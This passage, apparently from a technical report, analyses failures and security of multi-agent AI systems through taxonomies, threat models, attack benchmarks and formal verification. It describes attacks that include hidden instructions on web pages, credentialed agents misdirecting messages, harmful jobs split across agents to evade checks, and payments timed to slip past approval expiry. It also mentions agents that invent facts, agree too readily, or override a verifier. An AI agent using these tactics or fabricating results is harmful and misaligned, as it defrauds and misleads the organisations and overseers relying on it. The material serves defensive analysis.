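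Shah and colleagues' sample also favours faults that developers can fix in code, because it came from closed problem reports and accepted code changes, and they tried to remove users' mistakes, such as incorrect setup. Faults from training and from one customer's configuration are therefore probably much rarer in the sample than in practice.

### What makes a taxonomy good

With a good taxonomy, different people give the same failure the same label, the categories cover the failures that occur, and each label suggests a remedy.

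Pitre and colleagues had three annotators label each of 200 failed debates. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two annotators both chose by the number that either chose. If one annotator picks "consensus" and "recovery" and another picks "consensus" and "reasoning", they share one label out of three and score 0.33. The annotators scored 0.82 on the broad categories and 0.73 on the narrower ones.

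The Jaccard index doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Two annotators who marked every debate "recovery" and "consensus" without reading it would score a perfect 1. MAST's 0.88 is a Cohen's kappa, which does correct for chance, so it can't be compared directly with these figures. The correction can be large. When Pitre and colleagues had a language model label the same debates twice for premature consensus, the two runs agreed on 81% of them, but kappa was only 0.62.

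Clearer criteria can improve agreement. When two of Shah's team first judged which software projects counted as agent systems, their agreement (kappa) was 0.32. It rose to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria. They coded the faults in batches and settled disagreements by discussion, which makes the labels more consistent but doesn't show whether newcomers would apply them the same way.

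To test coverage, Pitre and colleagues asked annotators to describe each failure in their own words, without seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 98.1% fitted a broad category and 93.4% fitted a narrower label. This is a strong test because the taxonomy could not influence what the annotators noticed. Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, and 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. This is weaker evidence because the developers could see the taxonomy and may not have remembered faults it omitted.

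A taxonomy with only one category would pass the first two tests perfectly, so the third matters most in practice. Pitre and colleagues recommend a different response to each kind of error. For example, agents that agree too early should check the evidence, and agents with a wrong framing should reconsider the question. These suggestions are sensible, but Pitre and colleagues did not use the debates to test whether each remedy works best for the error it is meant for. Letting agents retrieve supporting documents had the largest effect of any design change. It cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions and reduced several kinds of error at once.

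### One symptom with five origins

Wang and colleagues tested how much a symptom reveals about where an error entered. For each of 95 failed runs, a language model filled in a 38-field form covering where the error began, how it spread, who noticed it and which safeguards could have caught it. The model also labelled each run's symptoms using MAST.

The label "incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs, and the error had five different kinds of origin:

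| Origin of the error | Runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision despite adequate information | 16 |
| An invented fact or result | 16 |
| A garbled hand-off between agents | 6 |
| A misread or ignored observation | 4 |
| A defective task description | 2 |

Checking failed in all 44 runs, but different errors need different checks. Catching an invented fact requires looking for its source, while catching a garbled hand-off requires comparing the task with the user's original request.

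A failure's symptom can even suggest a remedy that the system already has. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs web, file and programming agents. In some runs, the orchestrator detected that the agents were stuck in a loop and changed the next step, but it kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error.

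Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents to an earlier saved state would not have helped much either. It would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 others the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements.

Existing labels missed crashes caused by content filters altogether. Who&When, a public dataset of failed runs, contains 58 runs of Magentic-One. In 26 of them (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A text search found these crashes, so the result doesn't depend on the annotating model.

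The dataset's annotators had to name a responsible agent and a decisive step for every run. For the 25 runs with an invented answer, they blamed the orchestrator in 4 and another agent in 21. Those labels may be partly right, since an agent could have made a serious mistake before the crash. But the annotators had no label for an answer made up by the harness. Anyone who used the labels to improve the web-browsing agent could have worked on it for weeks without fixing the crash.

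The four sources cover this failure, because a harness that treats a crash as an answer has a design fault. The purchasing system would have the same kind of fault if it reported "approved" whenever the checker crashed.

### One purchasing failure under each scheme

In the purchasing system's false confirmation, the checker counts the researcher's guess about a supplier's bank and the planner's repetition of it as two confirmations. The table gives the closest label for this error in each scheme.

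| Scheme | Closest label | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Miscoordination, with network effects as a risk factor | Improve communication, because the agents already share a goal |
| Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Cascading reliability failure or conformity bias | Make the researcher more reliable, or have an agent challenge the consensus |
| Reid and colleagues, 2026 | False consensus under singular governance | The company can fix the problem alone, for example with independent verdicts |
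| Bryan and colleagues | Invented fact or loss of data provenance | Record where the bank details came from |
| Pitre and colleagues | Premature consensus | Check the evidence before agreeing |
| Shah and colleagues | No close match; the nearest is missing input validation | Inspect the code that accepts the researcher's report |
| Wang and colleagues | Invented fact | Refuse to store a fact without a source |

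Several of the labels lead to the same fix, which is to keep the source attached to the account number and check it before paying.

Under the four sources, this is an interaction fault. That label doesn't cover who can fix the problem or whether the agents shared a goal. Those questions would matter more if a supplier's agent had provided the false account number.

The four sources are more helpful with the retailer's split orders. "Conflict" and "mixed motive dynamics" both describe the struggle between the two agents. Calling the failure a configuration fault identifies the incompatible targets the company set before the agents started. The approval rule also has a design fault if it applies only to single orders. Adding up related orders would close that loophole.

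### Where the four sources do worse

Nobody has yet measured whether annotators would agree on which of the four sources caused a failure. They would probably disagree most often about failures with several causes, which are common. In 34 of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure.

Even the false confirmation may have more than one cause. The researcher may have learned in training to guess when it lacks information, and the design let it pass the guess on without a source. An investigator can list training, design and interaction as causes, but the list doesn't show how they combined.

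Two failures could both be classified as "training and configuration" and still need different repairs. Suppose the payer settles a false invoice for 20,000 euros because the checker is too agreeable and an administrator typed a limit of 50,000 euros instead of 5,000. Correcting either fault would have stopped the payment. Now suppose a supplier learns the company's maximum price both from the researcher's indiscreet email and from a shared file that an administrator left open. The company has to correct both faults to keep the price secret. An investigator therefore also needs to ask what would have happened without each fault.

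Some causes also don't appear in a trace, the record of what the agents wrote and did. A trace can show that the checker approved a false invoice, but it usually takes further runs to find out whether the model learned to be agreeable in training or would have refused under a different prompt.

For this reason, the 95 runs can't be used to estimate how many failures come from each source. Wrong decisions made despite adequate information were the most common origin, at 42%, and these could come from training, the instructions or earlier messages. Wang and colleagues traced only one fault to the model or its computing system and none to human organisation. But the agents in these datasets worked without people, and a trace doesn't show a model's training, so the low numbers are not evidence that such causes are rare.

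Reid and colleagues describe three ways an attempt to find the responsible agent can fail. The record may have gaps, or it may be complete but too complicated for anyone to identify the decisive step. In the third case, which they call diffuse causation, there is no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two cases, but in the third only the whole group of agents can be held responsible.

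"Interaction" could easily become a catch-all for failures that investigators can't explain, so they should use the label only after testing the agents alone and ruling out the settings. Otherwise, they should record the source as unknown. Unknown sources might be common. The model that annotated the 95 runs had the full traces and a detailed protocol, but it rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them.

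## Threat modelling organised by the source of failure

Taxonomies mostly help people explain failures that have already happened. Operators write a threat model before a failure, to specify what they want to protect, from whom, what that party can do, and what has to hold for the protection to work. They can easily take for granted that the design has no gaps, that the models learned no harmful habits, that the settings are right, and that agents which behave well alone will behave well together. Each of these assumptions corresponds to one of the four sources of failure, and a threat model makes them specific enough to test.

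### From assets to assumptions

An analyst begins with the assets, which are whatever the principal needs to protect. The purchasing company's assets include its money, its maximum price for gloves and its record of who approved each order. The money must go only to approved suppliers, the maximum price must stay secret, and the record must stay accurate.

The next step is to find the trust boundaries, the points where information or authority passes between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. One is between a supplier's web page and the researcher. Another is between the researcher and the payer because, although the company owns both, only the payer can spend money.

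Then the analyst describes the adversaries. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and distinguish four positions from which an adversary can start:

- **External:** controls only outside content or services, such as a supplier's web page.
- **User:** works through an ordinary login, like an employee who orders gloves to resell.
- **Member:** controls one or more of the agents.
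- **Infrastructure:** controls something the agents share, such as the order database.

Adversaries in the same position can do different amounts of damage. One captured agent may only be able to send messages, while another can also edit a supplier register. The threat model therefore has to list an adversary's powers separately from its position and state how long it can keep them.

Finally, the analyst writes down the assumptions the protection depends on, in a form that a test could refute. For example, a tester can check the claim "No text from a web page can reach the account field of a payment" by putting a made-up account number on a page and seeing whether it reaches that field, whereas "The payer is secure" is too vague to test. Even when each assumption is plausible, the risk grows with their number. If a system depends on ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, there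 is about a 40% chance that at least one is false.

A threat model can also go out of date while the system runs. Yang and colleagues note that many experiments keep the agents and their permissions fixed, whereas real systems may start new agents and pass authority to them. Classical methods for reaching agreement tolerate faulty members only if they make up less than a third of the group, so a group of seven can tolerate two. But if each of those two can start two helpers that also count as members, the attacker controls six of eleven. Assuming that fewer than a third of members are faulty is therefore of little use unless the threat model also states who can add members.

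### What changes with agents

In most software, a programmer decides in advance what the program will do with a supplier's web page. An agent reads the page as text and may follow an instruction in it. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' permissions, therefore assumes that an attacker may control web content, tool outputs and messages between agents, and that the model may misread any of them. The system relies on cryptographic keys and on ordinary software that every tool call must pass through. An agent can use only the permissions in a signed token, and can pass on only a narrower set.

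*AGENTCAP* acknowledges that this guarantee depends on someone writing the policy and correctly identifying which actions a task needs. The system would enforce a mistyped payment limit as strictly as a correct one.

Agents also make outsider status a less reliable sign of a threat. An adversary may have a valid account and use it only in permitted ways, for example by sending a correctly signed message that claims an approval the sender has no right to give.

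Harm can occur without an adversary. The payer sends money to the same wrong account whether a fraudster planted the account number or the researcher guessed it. Engineers have traditionally analysed attacks and accidents separately, but here both depend on the assumption that someone has confirmed the number, so it makes sense to test that assumption once for both. Yang and colleagues count a change in accuracy or behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a stated property. This restriction is useful because without it every bug would belong in the threat model.

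Checking messages one at a time can miss failures that arise from several messages together. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which agents combined harmless fragments into a harmful prompt, and others in which individually truthful reports led a group to a false belief.

### The OWASP guide and its extension

OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) takes OWASP's general list of threats to AI agents and applies it to real multi-agent systems. The guide complements this list with MAESTRO, a method that Huang (2025) introduced two months earlier in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. The analyst examines each layer of the architecture separately and then looks for threats that cross from one layer to another (MAESTRO's *Overview*).

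Grouping threats by layer shows where in the system each one takes effect, which helps an engineer decide where to look. It is less helpful for working out who has to fix the problem. An over-agreeable model and a sentence missing from the checker's prompt can each cause the same false approval in the same place, but different people have to fix them.

In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compared OWASP's guide with research on multi-agent security and proposed 17 additional classes of threat. They judged that the guide missed ten of these and only partly covered the other seven. Several involve authority, as when a verifier inherits permission to carry out the tasks it is supposed to check, or a planner forces an action through over the verifier's objections. In another class, an attacker splits a harmful job between agents so that each part is acceptable on its own.

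Most of the 17 classes can also occur without an attacker. In "goal drift", for example, a task changes slightly each time one agent passes it to the next, until the last agent does something nobody asked for. One class comes from a defence. A filter that rewrites messages to remove hidden instructions may also remove context that the recipient needs. In the purchasing system, such a filter could delete the line that gives the pack size and cause the order for 2,000 pairs of gloves.

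The extension lists possible threats but has no data on how common they are. Some of its classes also overlap. For example, "metric overfitting" and "evaluation framework failures" both cover agents that score well on a bad measure. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt recommend testing systems by delaying or corrupting messages to see whether other agents detect the problem. This suits threats that involve no adversary, because testers can cause the accidents rather than wait for them to happen.

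### What frameworks cover and what researchers have tested

A company could instead adopt a ready-made security framework. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) compared 16 of them against 193 threats in nine categories. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, whose documents include guidance on threat modelling, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. It was strongest on design, while a toolkit from the US Department of Defense was strongest on development and operation. Five of the threats had no coverage in any framework. The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, where an agent behaves differently on the same input (an average of 1.231 on a three-point scale), and data leakage (1.340).

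Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covered a majority of any category. This seems to contradict the 65.3%, because a framework can't cover most threats overall without covering most of at least one category. Both results could be right if the scale runs from 1 for no coverage to 3 for full coverage, and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. A framework that covered nothing would then get 33%, and 65.3% would mean an average score of 1.96, slightly less than halfway from no coverage to full coverage.

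The list of threats has weaknesses too. A language model generated about 1,700 candidates from a technical description of agent systems, and one certified professional did the first expert review. The comparison is reasonable evidence that no single framework is enough, but a small difference between two frameworks' scores means little. The scores also don't show whether the threats a framework omits are likely or serious.

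Another gap is between the threats researchers have described and those they have tested. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) surveys 66 studies. For each threat, it records the part of the system affected, the boundary crossed, the security property violated, and the kinds of agent system in which researchers have tested the threat. It then examines 22 studies that attacked agents and published code or data, along with 11 benchmarks.

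These tests concentrated on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents. Complex groups, long tasks and interactions with people received less attention. Ten of the 11 benchmarks came from the same studies, so they add little independent evidence. Baek and colleagues warn that their sample leaves out experiments without public materials, so the gaps may be smaller than they look.

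An attack on a group of agents may not reveal anything specific to groups. Yang and colleagues recommend removing the connection between the agents and running the attack again. If the harm stays the same, it comes from a weakness in a single agent. If it shrinks or disappears, the interaction between the agents contributed to it. This test doesn't work for collusion, which can't exist without a relationship between the agents, so researchers have to compare different forms of the relationship instead.

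### An adversary with valid credentials

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark in which the adversary is a legitimate participant. The adversary runs one agent with valid credentials, sees only what that agent's role allows and uses only the protocol's normal operations. In one finance task, a coordinator has to find out whether a batch of payments has been approved, and a payment operator then either holds the batch or prepares it for submission. The adversary changes its agent's public description so that the coordinator chooses that agent as the source of the approval status.

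Every malicious task has a benign twin with the same goal, roles, tools and starting records. The benchmark contains 975 such pairs, covering five business areas and three protocols: the decentralised Agent Network Protocol (ANP), A2A, and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which sends messages through a central coordinator. Liu and colleagues ran all the pairs with MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

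The study counted local success and harm separately. In the finance task, the attack succeeds locally when the coordinator chooses the wrong service. It causes harm only if this changes the final decision, which the payment operator can prevent by checking the approval elsewhere. The table shows the range across the three models for four of the 15 combinations of protocol and attack.

| Attack | Protocol | Local success | Local successes that led to harm |
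|---|---|---|---|
| False content | A2A | 98.1–99.9% | 88.9–91.7% |
| False content | ANP | 89.1–97.3% | 7.1–19.4% |
| Misdirected messages | A2A | 96.9–99.8% | 72.5–75.0% |
| Misdirected messages | BCS | 48.3–66.7% | 100% |

Local success was therefore a poor predictor of harm. With GLM-5.2, about 7% of all false-content attacks on ANP ended in harm, compared with about 67% of misdirected messages on BCS, even though the false-content attacks succeeded locally far more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that later agents often reinterpreted false content or asked for evidence before relying on it. A misdirected message changes which agent acts next, and later checks rarely corrected that change.

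The share of local successes that led to harm also varied by model, averaging 76% with GPT-5.6 Terra, 80% with MiniMax-M3 and 88% with GLM-5.2. The model that ran the agents also judged some of the outcomes, so it may have repeated the agents' mistakes. All the consequences were simulated, and the benchmark excludes adversaries that collude or steal credentials.

The protocols' own logs often did not contain enough information to identify the agents at fault. An investigating model scored 29.7% with these logs, where 100% means naming exactly the right agents. It scored 95.5% with records that also linked each choice of participant to the message, its use and the result. With ANP's logs, which recorded who connected to whom but not which agent used the answer, it scored zero.

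### The purchasing system's threat model

Suppose the company wants money to go only to approved suppliers, in the right amount. Its adversaries are a dishonest supplier, who controls a web page and can send emails, and an employee with an ordinary login. The company assumes that its bank is honest and that nobody has stolen the payer's key. The table covers one important assumption for each source of failure.

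| Source | Assumption that can fail | Who could exploit it | Evidence that would reveal it | Who can fix it | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Every account number that reaches the payer comes from the supplier register | Anyone who can edit a page the researcher reads | A made-up account number on a test page turns up in a payment task | The developer of the purchasing software | The payment tool accepts a supplier number and looks up the account itself |
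| Training | The checker rejects a false invoice even if the planner calls it correct | A supplier whose claims the planner repeats | The checker passes more false invoices when the planner endorses them, under several ordinary prompts | The model's developer, though the company can switch models | Ordinary code compares the invoice with the order, and the checker decides before it reads the planner's opinion |
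| Configuration | Any payment above 5,000 euros waits for a person's approval | A supplier or employee who learns that the real limit is higher | A test payment of 5,001 euros goes through | The company's administrator | A second person confirms changes to limits, and unanswered requests expire |
| Interaction | Two confirmations of a new account come from two sources | A supplier who plants the first claim, though an honest guess is enough | Agents that reject the claim when tested alone accept it as a group | The company together with the software's developer | The harness counts original sources instead of messages, and an employee phones the supplier on a known number |

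The configuration row includes expiry because Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that exploits it. If the system approves any request that nobody answers within two hours, an attacker can submit a large payment on a Friday evening and have the money before anyone returns on Monday.

The column on who can fix each failure follows from what each party controls. A model's developer can test the model against attacks before release and tell customers about significant changes. The developer of the agent software can build in limits on tools, rules for delegation and a way to stop the agents without their cooperation. The deployer, here the purchasing company, has to restrict permissions to what the job requires, decide which actions need a person, and test the agents together even if each has passed its own evaluation. If the company runs an open model on its own computers, it has to do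 more of this work itself.

Some duties have no obvious owner. If a thousand companies use the same checker model, a weakness in it could affect all of them at once, but no single company can test for that. They would have to share results or rely on the model's developer to collect them.

Each defence needs examination too. Yang and colleagues propose describing each one by the path it blocks, what it can observe, when it can intervene, what it relies on, and what people can repair if it fails. The payment tool's register lookup blocks the path from a web page to the bank and acts before money moves. But it relies on a correct register, so it fails if a setting lets the researcher edit the register. The design defence therefore adds a configuration assumption, which belongs in the next version of the table.

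It is easy to leave repair out of a threat model. If the company discovers a false account number and removes it from the register, the researcher may still have the number in memory and reintroduce it next month. Yang and colleagues found far less research on recovering from such contamination than on how it spreads.

### What a list of attacks would miss

A typical list of attacks on the purchasing system would include hidden instructions on web pages, impersonated suppliers, stolen credentials and poisoned memory. Such a list is quick to use and draws on real experience. It would probably help the company find the design fault in the first row, because hidden instructions are a well-known way to exploit it.

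The mistyped payment limit and the researcher's honest guess about a new bank account would be harder to find because neither is an attack. An over-agreeable checker could approve mistaken invoices from the first day, but might go unnoticed until a supplier exploited it.

A list of threats can also lead to narrow repairs. A company worried about hidden instructions may install a filter for suspicious sentences, while the payer continues to accept any account number it receives. The next false number may come from a misread page, which the filter would not catch. Starting from the payer's assumption that the numbers it receives are correct leads to a repair that works in both cases.

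Ranking attacks by how often they succeed would also ignore how much harm they do. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, false content on ANP would rank above misdirected messages on BCS, though the misdirected messages caused far more harm. The company should therefore consider what happens after an attack succeeds and how much damage would result.

The four sources are a poor fit for failures by the people who run a system, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The table relies on employees reading requests for approval and on someone acting on warnings. The company should record these assumptions and test them, for example by sending a false invoice for approval on a busy afternoon. It is also useful to check the finished table against a list of known attacks, since an attack that fits no row probably means an assumption is missing.

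### The advice to trust no agent

Security specialists often advise companies to verify every request, whoever sends it. If agents followed this advice literally, each would repeat the others' work, and excessive checking has its own drawbacks, as Chen's survival game showed. A more practical version is to check only whether the sender has authority for the effects its message would have.

Liu and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, which they call a Guard, on 195 pairs of finance tasks with MiniMax-M3. The Guard can let an agent keep a result as information without letting that result authorise a payment. It reduced local success from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of local successes that led to harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. Multiplying these averages suggests that harm fell from roughly 56% of attacks to 17%.

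The share of pairs in which both runs finished also fell, from 99.8% to 95.1%. For false claims about an agent's abilities on BCS, it was 76.7%. Because a pair counts as unfinished if either run fails, these figures don't show how many honest tasks the Guard interrupted. The experiment didn't measure delays or computing costs.

The Guard's value depends on how common attacks are. If one task in 1,000 involves an attack, then in 10,000 tasks the Guard would prevent harm in about four and might interrupt as many as 470, or nearly 120 for each harm prevented. That may be worthwhile for large payments, but probably not for looking up the colour of a glove. The company would therefore do better to place the Guard in front of the payer than between every pair of agents.

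A system also can't avoid trust altogether. *AGENTCAP* relies on the policy, the keys and the software that enforces them instead of the model's judgement. Moving trust from agents to a central service helps only if that service is trustworthy.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town whose agents belonged to three organisations. A central host prevented all crimes while it was honest, but when it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own organisation's agents and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. A shared record that each organisation checked for itself prevented both problems in 10 runs with the same cheating. However, the researchers had helped design the technology and used only Grok models.

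For the four purchasing agents, a central register is a reasonable choice because they all work for the company that runs it. If a supplier's agent joins, no single company has authority over every agent, and each company has a reason to keep a record that the other can't change. The purchasing company can still use what the supplier's agent tells it about prices and stock, but it should not let that agent's messages change where it sends payments.

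## Checking coordination protocols with formal methods

Some assumptions in a threat model are precise enough to prove. "No payment goes out without prior approval" is one, because software can record both the payment and the approval. Testing covers only some of the orders in which agents might act. Two agents that take ten steps each can interleave those steps in 184,756 ways, and a fault may show up in only a few of them.

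Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a simplified description of a system, called a model, has a stated property. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 studies on the safety of agents' plans and found that most automated verification relies on a technique called model checking.

### States, transitions and properties

To use model checking, an engineer models the system as a set of states and transitions between them. A state records everything the model tracks at one moment. For a single glove order, the state could record whether the employee has requested the gloves, whether the checker has approved the purchase, and whether the payer has paid. The engineer also specifies a property the system should have, such as "the payer never pays for an order that the checker hasn't approved".

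A program called a model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible transition, then every transition from the states it has reached, until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that violates the property being checked, it returns the path to that state, called a counterexample. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, it has proved that the property holds in every run of the model.

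Suppose the planner sends an order to the checker and the payer at the same time. The model checker finds a two-step counterexample in which the employee requests gloves and the payer pays without the checker's approval. If the payer can act only after the checker approves, this sequence can't occur.

Many requirements concern more than one moment, so engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds operators for time. "Always" (G, for "globally") means in this state and every later one. "Eventually" (F, for "future") means in this state or some later one, and "next" (X) means in the state that follows. Two of the company's requirements, with an arrow for "if ... then", are:

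- **No payment without prior approval:** G(paid → approved)
- **Every request eventually answered:** G(requested → F answered)

The "next" operator, X, suits immediate reactions, such as freezing payments in the step after a supplier's account number changes, written as G(account changed → X payments frozen). It is awkward for groups of agents because an agent that has nothing to do with the change may take the next step.

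The approval rule is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A single unapproved payment violates it, and nothing later can undo the violation. The rule about answers is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. No finite record can show a violation of this rule, because the answer might still come. A model checker can find a violation by searching for a run that gets stuck or repeats forever without an answer. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes such a loop, in which agent A delegates a task to agent B and B delegates it back.

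Both formulas are easy to satisfy in useless ways. If "approved" is one fact for the whole system, Monday's approval of a glove order also covers Tuesday's payment to someone else, so the engineer has to tie the approval and the payment to the same order, amount and account. An answer after ten years satisfies the liveness property, and a system that immediately refuses every request satisfies both formulas.

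Allegrini and colleagues wrote 30 properties for systems that use A2A between agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Two of them closely resemble the company's two properties. One requires that no subtask starts before the subtasks it depends on have finished, and the other requires that every user request eventually gets a response. Another property requires that every call to an outside tool eventually gets a response. The purchasing company can't prove this about a supplier's server, so it has to treat it as an assumption and plan for the server being down.

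### Two agents that wait for each other

Agents that share records often lock them so that only one agent can change a record at a time. Suppose the payer needs an order and the supplier's record to make a payment, and locks the order first. The planner needs the same two records to change a delivery date, but locks the supplier's record first. Each agent waits if the other holds a lock it needs, and releases both locks when it finishes.

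| State | Payer has locked | Planner has locked | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing | 2 or 4 |
| 2 | Order | Nothing | 3 or 6 |
| 3 | Order and supplier | Nothing | 1 |
| 4 | Nothing | Supplier | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | Nothing | Supplier and order | 1 |
| 6 | Order | Supplier | None |

These are all the reachable states, because any other combination would have two agents holding the same lock. State 6 is a deadlock. The payer holds the order and waits for the supplier's record, while the planner holds the supplier's record and waits for the order. The shortest counterexample is 1, 2, 6. In testing, the agents might pass through states 1, 2 and 3 a thousand times before the planner happened to start during state 2.

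The standard fix is to make both agents lock the order first. The planner can then no longer hold the supplier's record without also holding the order, so a new state, in which the planner holds only the order, replaces states 4 and 6. Each of the five resulting states has a next step.

Agents can avoid deadlock if the locks are numbered and each agent takes them only in increasing order. The agent holding the highest-numbered lock in use can only be waiting for a higher one, which nobody holds, so it can always continue. This argument applies to any number of agents and locks, whereas a search of the system's possible states covers only the number the engineer modelled. Both assume that agents finish their work and release their locks. If an agent crashes while holding a lock, the others can still wait forever.

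A protocol that never deadlocks can still leave an agent waiting forever. In the repaired model, the payer can lock and release the records endlessly while the planner waits, so "the planner eventually gets both records" is false. The engineer can fix this by having the harness serve waiting agents in the order they asked.

Language models do get stuck in this way. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five of them on the "dining philosophers", a classic deadlock problem. Five agents sit around a table with five forks, and each needs the two forks beside it to eat. When all the agents moved at once without talking, the share of games that ended in deadlock ranged from 25% (GPT-5.2) to 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. As well as permanent deadlocks, these figures include games that ran out of time and jams that an agent could have ended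 by putting down a fork.

Adding one paragraph to the prompt cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to zero in 20 games. The paragraph told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to take the left, which rules out a full circle of agents waiting on one another. Three rounds of messages before each move also eliminated the deadlocks, but a single round made almost no difference. With only 20 games, the true rate under the new prompt could be as high as 16%. The prompt also relies on the agents following it, a dependence that can be removed by using a harness that grants locks only in the correct order.

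### TraceFix: repairing a protocol from its counterexamples

Real tasks involve far more states than anyone can list by hand. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, had a language model write coordination protocols and used a model checker to find their faults. The model checker, TLC, works on descriptions in TLA+, a language for specifying systems in which several things happen at once. The procedure has six steps:

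1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the resources they share, and the channels between them, including the kinds of message each channel may carry.
2. Opus writes each agent's coordination steps in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary programming and that software translates into TLA+. Where an agent has a decision to make, such as whether to approve a draft, the program lists every option.
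3. TLC explores every order of steps and every decision, normally with at most three waiting messages per channel.
4. If TLC finds a violation, Opus uses the counterexample to edit the program, and TLC checks it again.
5. When TLC finds no more violations, each agent receives its own part of the program in its prompt.
6. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the list from step 1 doesn't allow.

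TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock, that the agents can't deadlock, and that no locks are held or messages unread when they finish. Xia and colleagues left out liveness checks because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft, and requiring every task to end would rule out correct protocols that allow this.

The method was tested on 48 tasks for three to seven agents, such as joint software development, medical consultations and laboratory work. TLC accepted 30 of the protocols at the first attempt and the other 18 after one to four repairs. Checking each finished protocol took less than a minute. The nine tasks that involved only locks, including a dining-philosophers task with seven agents, all passed at the first attempt because Opus's first drafts already had agents acquire locks in a fixed order.

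The harder faults came from messages between agents. In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor wrote a survey paper together. TLC found a 97-step path on which the analyst answered one request from each researcher and then stopped. The reviewer asked one researcher for a revision, and that researcher asked the analyst for new data but got no reply, which left the researcher, the reviewer and the editor waiting forever. Opus changed the analyst to keep working until every researcher had finished, then fixed a similar fault in the reviewer. TLC explored 7.7 million states of the repaired protocol and found no violation.

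Xia and colleagues also compared four ways of running the agents in simulations of the same 48 tasks. The table gives the results from 432 runs of each version with GPT-5-mini. In a livelock, agents keep acting without making progress.

| How the agents ran | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompts, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
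| Protocol in the prompts, without checks on channels and locks | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A central program that managed all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room, without a protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The central program prevented the most deadlocks but often left work unfinished, because it couldn't adapt when a tool failed. Enforcement mattered more with a weaker model. When GPT-5-nano replaced GPT-5-mini, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitored and centrally managed agents, but by 30 to 36 points for the others.

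This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of model checking, since the first two groups had the same protocol in their prompts. A separate experiment isolates it by comparing a protocol that had passed TLC's check with a version that had failed it, on 15 tasks with the monitor on. With the protocol that passed, deadlocks and livelocks fell from 42 of 135 runs to 19, and average completion rose from 73% to 82%. The difference was largest when the researchers made tools fail.

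The 19 failures happened even though TLC had proved that the protocols couldn't deadlock. TLC had not ruled out livelock, and its proof applies only if agents follow the program's order of steps. The monitor checks whether an agent may use a channel, but not whether it does so at the right time. Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's place in the program. That would solve part of the problem, though the central program's results suggest that strict control can prevent agents from recovering from unexpected events.

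In some of the hardest tasks, the proofs also don't cover everything the agents do. Five of the 29 repair attempts were made because a search took too long, and they lowered the limit on messages or simplified how agents retry failed steps. The simulated agents kept the full set of retries, so the model that TLC checked didn't include some of their behaviour.

A counterexample doesn't show how common a fault is either. In a software task, TLC found a deadlock like the one between the payer and the planner. A developer held the code repository while waiting for the build server, and a testing agent held the build server while waiting for the repository. Opus repaired the protocol by never letting either agent hold both. The faulty and repaired versions each ran nine times without deadlock or livelock. But with two injected tool failures, the faulty version completed 71% of its objectives and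 the repaired one completed them all. The faulty version also had a reviewer that stopped too early, so the possible deadlock may not explain this difference.

### Arbitrary choices or probabilities

A formal model of a group of agents must specify what the language models might do. TraceFix represents each decision as an arbitrary choice, and the model checker tries every option, however unlikely. A proof therefore holds for any language model that always chooses one of the listed options.

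The drawback is that a choice the agent would make once in a million orders counts as much as one it makes every day. If the payer may respond to any message by paying, the approval property fails. This failure is a useful warning because the harness can block the payment. Liveness failures are often unhelpful, because a checker agent that is free to reject an order will reject it forever on some path.

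Formal methods can also estimate how likely a failure is. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which uses recorded runs to estimate how often each state follows another and then calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe one. Suppose the payer attempts an unapproved payment in one out of every 200 orders in the company's records. If the orders are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in 100 orders is about 39%. In driving tests, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%.

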